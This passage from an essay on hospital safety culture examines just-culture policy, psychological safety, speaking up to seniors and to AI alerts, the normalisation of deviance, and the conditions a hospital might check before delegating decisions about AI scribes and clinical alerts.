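- **Risky habit:** she skims her drafts on busy afternoons, as her colleagues do, because nothing has ever gone wrong. Her manager coaches her and tries to remove whatever makes skimming attractive.
- **Recklessness:** she knows the scribe has invented doses all week, and signs 40 notes unread so that she can leave early. The hospital may fairly discipline her.

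Under the policy, managers respond to the choice the doctor made, regardless of how badly the patient fared. A doctor who didn't read her notes should get the same response whether they all turned out to be correct or her patient ended up in intensive care. Managers find this hard, because few families will accept "we coached her" as an answer.

To help managers decide, the NHS published a guide in 2018 that takes them through five questions in order:

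1. Did she intend harm? If so, the matter may go to the police or her professional regulator.
2. Was she ill, or affected by drink or drugs? If so, she may need treatment or support.
3. Did she knowingly depart from a rule that was workable and in routine use? If not, singling her out is unlikely to be right.
4. Would colleagues with similar experience have done the same in her place? If so, the fault probably lies in the system.
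5. Were there other mitigating circumstances? If there were none, she may have to answer for what she did.

Most scribe cases would depend on the third and fourth questions. A rule that doctors must read every draft isn't workable in a clinic that leaves no time for reading. A hospital that plants errors in practice drafts already knows how many of the doctor's colleagues would have missed this one. Without such a test, a manager has to guess, and knowing that a patient was hurt makes almost any conduct look worse.

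Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argues that who draws the line between acceptable and reckless conduct matters more than where it falls. A department head who promised that the AI scribe would let the clinic see more patients may blame an incident on recklessness when the doctor involved blames an unmanageable workload. This is a strong reason for someone outside the department to classify its incidents, just as an outsider should grade its risks.

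A policy also has little effect until staff believe it. In the 2022 survey, 80% of managers and 58% of nurses disagreed that an incident report feels like writing up the person instead of the problem.

### Why a better team may report more errors

Psychological safety is the belief that one can ask a question, admit a mistake or raise a concern without humiliation or punishment. The idea owes much of its fame in hospitals to Amy Edmondson's 1996 paper *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, which compared drug errors across eight hospital units. Units whose members rated their nurse manager more highly had higher rates of detected errors, although Edmondson had expected well-led units to have fewer errors. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

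Edmondson then sent in a second researcher, who knew nothing of her findings, to watch the units and interview their staff. In the units with the most reports, nurses described mistakes as normal things to document. A nurse in a more punitive unit said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*. Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate reflects both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that their willingness may matter more when errors have serious consequences.

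Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew the true number of errors in any of them. The study shows that the well-led units' higher error counts are poor evidence that they made more mistakes, but it doesn't show that they made fewer.

Later research has partly separated the two influences. Infection Control Today's *Patient safety improves when leaders walk safety talk* describes a study in which a team led by Hannes Leroy surveyed nurses about their head nurse and their team, then examined errors six months later. Across 54 nursing teams, those that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer errors, while those with more psychological safety reported more. Head nurses whose actions matched their words tended to have teams with both. So a good head nurse could raise or lower the number of reported errors, and an executive looking at the total couldn't tell which effect was larger.

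The count becomes useful when the hospital compares it with a measure that staff can't influence. Suppose reviewers sample drafts from two departments and find wrong doses at the same rate in each, but doctors in one department flag three a month and doctors in the other flag none all year. The executive should worry about the second department. If she withdraws authority from the first because it has "more incidents", the other 38 departments will learn not to report errors.

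### Challenging a senior colleague

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had an unknown doctor telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. The capsules were harmless, and an observer stopped the 21 nurses who were about to give them. Eleven years later, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose. Nursing had changed in the meantime, but knowing the drug and being able to consult someone probably explain much of the difference.

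A nurse who doubts an AI tool is often closer to the position of Hofling's nurses, because neither she nor her colleagues on the ward know how the tool reached its answer.

The senior person's manner also matters, and the evidence for this is better because it comes from a randomised experiment. In 2014 Maria Barzallo Salazar and colleagues had 55 medical students assist at a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged some students to speak up and discouraged others, then later made a deliberate mistake. Of the students he had encouraged, 82% challenged him, compared with 30% of those he had discouraged. The gap may be smaller on a real ward, since the participants were students and no patient was at risk, but encouraging staff to speak up takes less money and effort than most safety measures.

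*A study of error reporting by nurses* (Munn, Lynn and Knafl, 2023), which surveyed more than 650 nurses and nurse managers, also found that inclusive leadership matters for speaking up. Whether people speak up depends on the subject too. In a 2017 survey of American junior doctors by William Martinez and colleagues, 71% of those who had seen a conventional safety threat, such as poor hand hygiene, said they spoke up about it, compared with 46% of those who had seen unprofessional behaviour. A junior doctor might find it much easier to mention that the scribe garbled a name than that the consultant never reads his drafts.

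### Challenging an alert

An alert may come with a protocol that a supervisor enforces. In 2025 the Associated Press reported on Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada. His hospital's computer flagged a new patient for possible sepsis, and the protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. Hart realised that the patient was on dialysis and that so much fluid could harm them. By his account, the supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway, and the patient got a slower infusion only because a nearby doctor intervened.

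Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California, told the Wall Street Journal in 2023 about a sepsis alert she was sure was wrong, because leukaemia can produce the same blood results. She drew the patient's blood anyway. She could have overridden the alert with a doctor's approval, but she said nurses faced discipline if they overrode an alert and were mistaken.

These are the nurses' own accounts, and they don't show how often such things happen. The same article cited a survey of 1,042 nurses by National Nurses United, a union that campaigns against many hospital uses of AI. Of the nurses surveyed, 24% said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were against patients' interests. Of those, 17% could override it themselves, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% couldn't override it at all. A union's survey may attract the members with the most complaints,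 so the 24% could be too high, but this bias is less likely to explain the answers about permission.

Clinicians don't always defer to computers. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Dismissing a drug alert takes one click and nobody asks about it afterwards, but overriding a sepsis alert may mean finding a doctor, explaining yourself and risking your job.

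Blame can make this worse. A nurse who follows a wrong alert can cite the protocol in her defence, but if she overrides a correct one, she has no such defence. Even a nurse who is 95% sure the alert is wrong then has a personal reason to obey it. A hospital could correct this by applying the same five questions to staff who follow an alert as to staff who override one, since giving a dialysis patient litres of fluid because of an alert is also a choice.

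A safety culture can't help with errors that nobody notices. The radiologists who followed false AI suggestions in Thomas Dratsch's experiment did so because they believed them, with no supervisor pressing them to agree.

### How a shortcut becomes normal

Staff may also notice a problem, report it properly, and still get used to it. The best-known account of this is sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which traces how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

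Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one of the rings, which the designers had not expected. Engineers investigated and calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal, and the joint had a second ring behind it as a backup. They judged the risk acceptable, and the next flights returned safely. When worse erosion appeared, they compared it with the erosion they had already accepted and widened the range they considered normal. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers disputed the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it.

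Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that the managers had mostly followed the rules. The erosion went through formal reviews, where people with the authority to accept the risk repeatedly did so. A hospital with signed risk acceptances could drift in the same way if each renewal compares this year's figures only with last year's.

The scribe makes drift easy, because skipping a check almost never has a visible result. If each of the imaginary hospital's 400 clinicians signed one draft a day unread, and one draft in 500 had a wrong dose, about two-thirds of them would go a whole year without a wrong dose in their unread notes. Those clinicians would conclude from experience that skipping a check is safe. But together the 400 would sign 88,000 unread notes a year, and the hospital's serious errors would rise from 26 to about 42.

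A safety lead could resist this by comparing each year's checks with the original acceptance. If an executive accepted the scribe on the understanding that doctors catch 90% of its errors, a later result of 80% means that twice as many errors get through. Someone then has to accept the risk again, even if the result fell only slightly from last year's 83%.

Vaughan also gives pressure from the launch schedule a large role, and hospitals have schedules too. Only 42% of nurses in the 2022 survey said that their unit had enough staff, and only about three-quarters said that their manager never wants shortcuts at busy times. In England, 41% of NHS staff aged 21 to 30 often or always feel burnt out because of work, according to Nuffield Trust's *Generational divides stark as NHS Staff Survey shows worrying signs* (2026). Staff of this age are often the ones who spend the most time with patients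 and have the least power to refuse extra work.

An AI scribe can add to this pressure if the hospital fills the time it saves with extra patients. Doctors may then skim their drafts even if nobody tells them to. A department head can sincerely ask her doctors to read every note and still set a patient target that makes reading them all impossible.

### Does better culture reduce harm?

Most studies find less harm where safety culture is better. Vikan and colleagues reviewed 34 studies, and in 76% of them higher culture scores accompanied lower rates of harm. But 32 of the 34 compared units or hospitals without changing anything. A ward that is short of nurses will probably have unhappy staff and more falls, even if neither causes the other. Staff may also rate their ward's culture poorly because it has just had a bad year. In about a fifth of the studies, nurses both rated the culture and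 estimated the harm.

The 76% is also generous, since a study could count as positive if any one aspect of culture was linked to any one kind of harm. One Chinese study in the review measured 12 aspects of culture and seven kinds of harm, which makes 84 possible pairs, and reported 12 significant links. Chance alone would produce about four. The excess suggests that some of the links are real, though most pairs showed no significant link. An earlier review, from 2013, pooled ten studies and found no significant link.

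The amount of harm reported depends partly on how willing staff are to report it, which is the problem Edmondson identified. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals* notes that in one American study of 37 nursing units, more support from management was associated with more reported falls. Management support is unlikely to cause falls, so nurses with more of it were probably more willing to report them.

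Experiments that try to change safety culture should provide stronger evidence, but they rarely isolate its effect. *Interventions to Increase Patient Safety in Long-Term Care Facilities* cites a 2013 review by Sallie Weaver and colleagues, in which team training improved staff's answers to safety culture surveys in 16 of 20 studies. Few of those studies measured harm.

The most encouraging result comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which trained surgical teams to brief each other before operations, debrief afterwards and challenge anything unsafe. In 2010, Julia Neily and colleagues reported that surgical deaths fell by 18% in a year at 74 trained hospitals and by 7% at 34 still waiting for training. The hospitals were not randomly assigned, and the briefings came with checklists, which might have prevented deaths by themselves.

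A controlled British study was much less encouraging. The Safer Patients Initiative tried to improve safety across whole hospitals, with support from senior leaders. *Defining and Measuring Organizational Transformation in Health Care* reports that when researchers compared four hospitals in the programme with 18 others, only one of 11 changes in the staff survey favoured the programme. The other hospitals were improving anyway, so a before-and-after study would have overstated the programme's effect.

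Norwegian research raises the possibility that safety culture improves after practice becomes safer. Arvid Haugen and colleagues introduced a surgical checklist to different specialties in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Staff's safety culture scores barely changed at the time. *Use of the Hospital Survey of Patient Safety Culture in Norwegian Hospitals* reports that by 2017, after a wider safety programme, scores at the main hospital had improved on eight aspects of culture, including the response to error.

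So it is fairly likely that certain practices reduce harm, but doubtful that raising survey scores does so by itself. Delegation depends on a more modest claim, that leaders' behaviour affects whether people speak up and report, and there is reasonable evidence for it. An executive who delegates a decision needs to hear about problems, so a culture that encourages reporting would be worth having even if it did nothing else for patients.

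### What a hospital could check before delegating

Nobody has compared hospitals that met a set of cultural conditions before delegating decisions about AI with hospitals that delegated without meeting them. None of the conditions below has a known threshold for when a hospital meets it. Some are based on research into hospital safety more generally, and others only on argument.

| Condition | How to check it | Basis |
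|---|---|---|
| Front-line staff expect fair treatment after an error | Survey nurses and doctors separately from managers, and interview staff in small departments | **Evidence**, mostly correlations between culture scores and harm |
| Senior clinicians invite challenge | Ask the most junior staff when they last challenged a senior, and what happened | **Evidence** from a randomised simulation with students |
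| The department's reports roughly match what independent sampling finds | Compare flagged errors with errors in a random sample of drafts | **Evidence** that report counts alone mislead |
| Staff hear what happened to their reports | Count the reports that received an answer | **Argument**, with survey evidence that many staff hear nothing |
| Staff can override or stop the tool in their own area without permission | Ask the night shift, then read the policy | **Argument** for AI, though nurses' power to stop central-line insertions was part of a successful programme |
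| The hospital judges following a tool by the same standard as overriding it | Review how managers handled past cases of both | **Argument** alone |
| Staff have time to check the output | Plant errors on an ordinary busy afternoon | **Evidence** that clinicians miss AI errors, but only **argument** that more time would help |
| Someone compares skipped checks with the original risk acceptance | Look for the comparison in the last annual review | **Argument**, from the Challenger case |
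| A senior executive still answers for safety after delegating | Ask which tools she has limited or stopped, and why | **Evidence**, but weak: Vogus and colleagues report that safety improved where chief executives were directly accountable |
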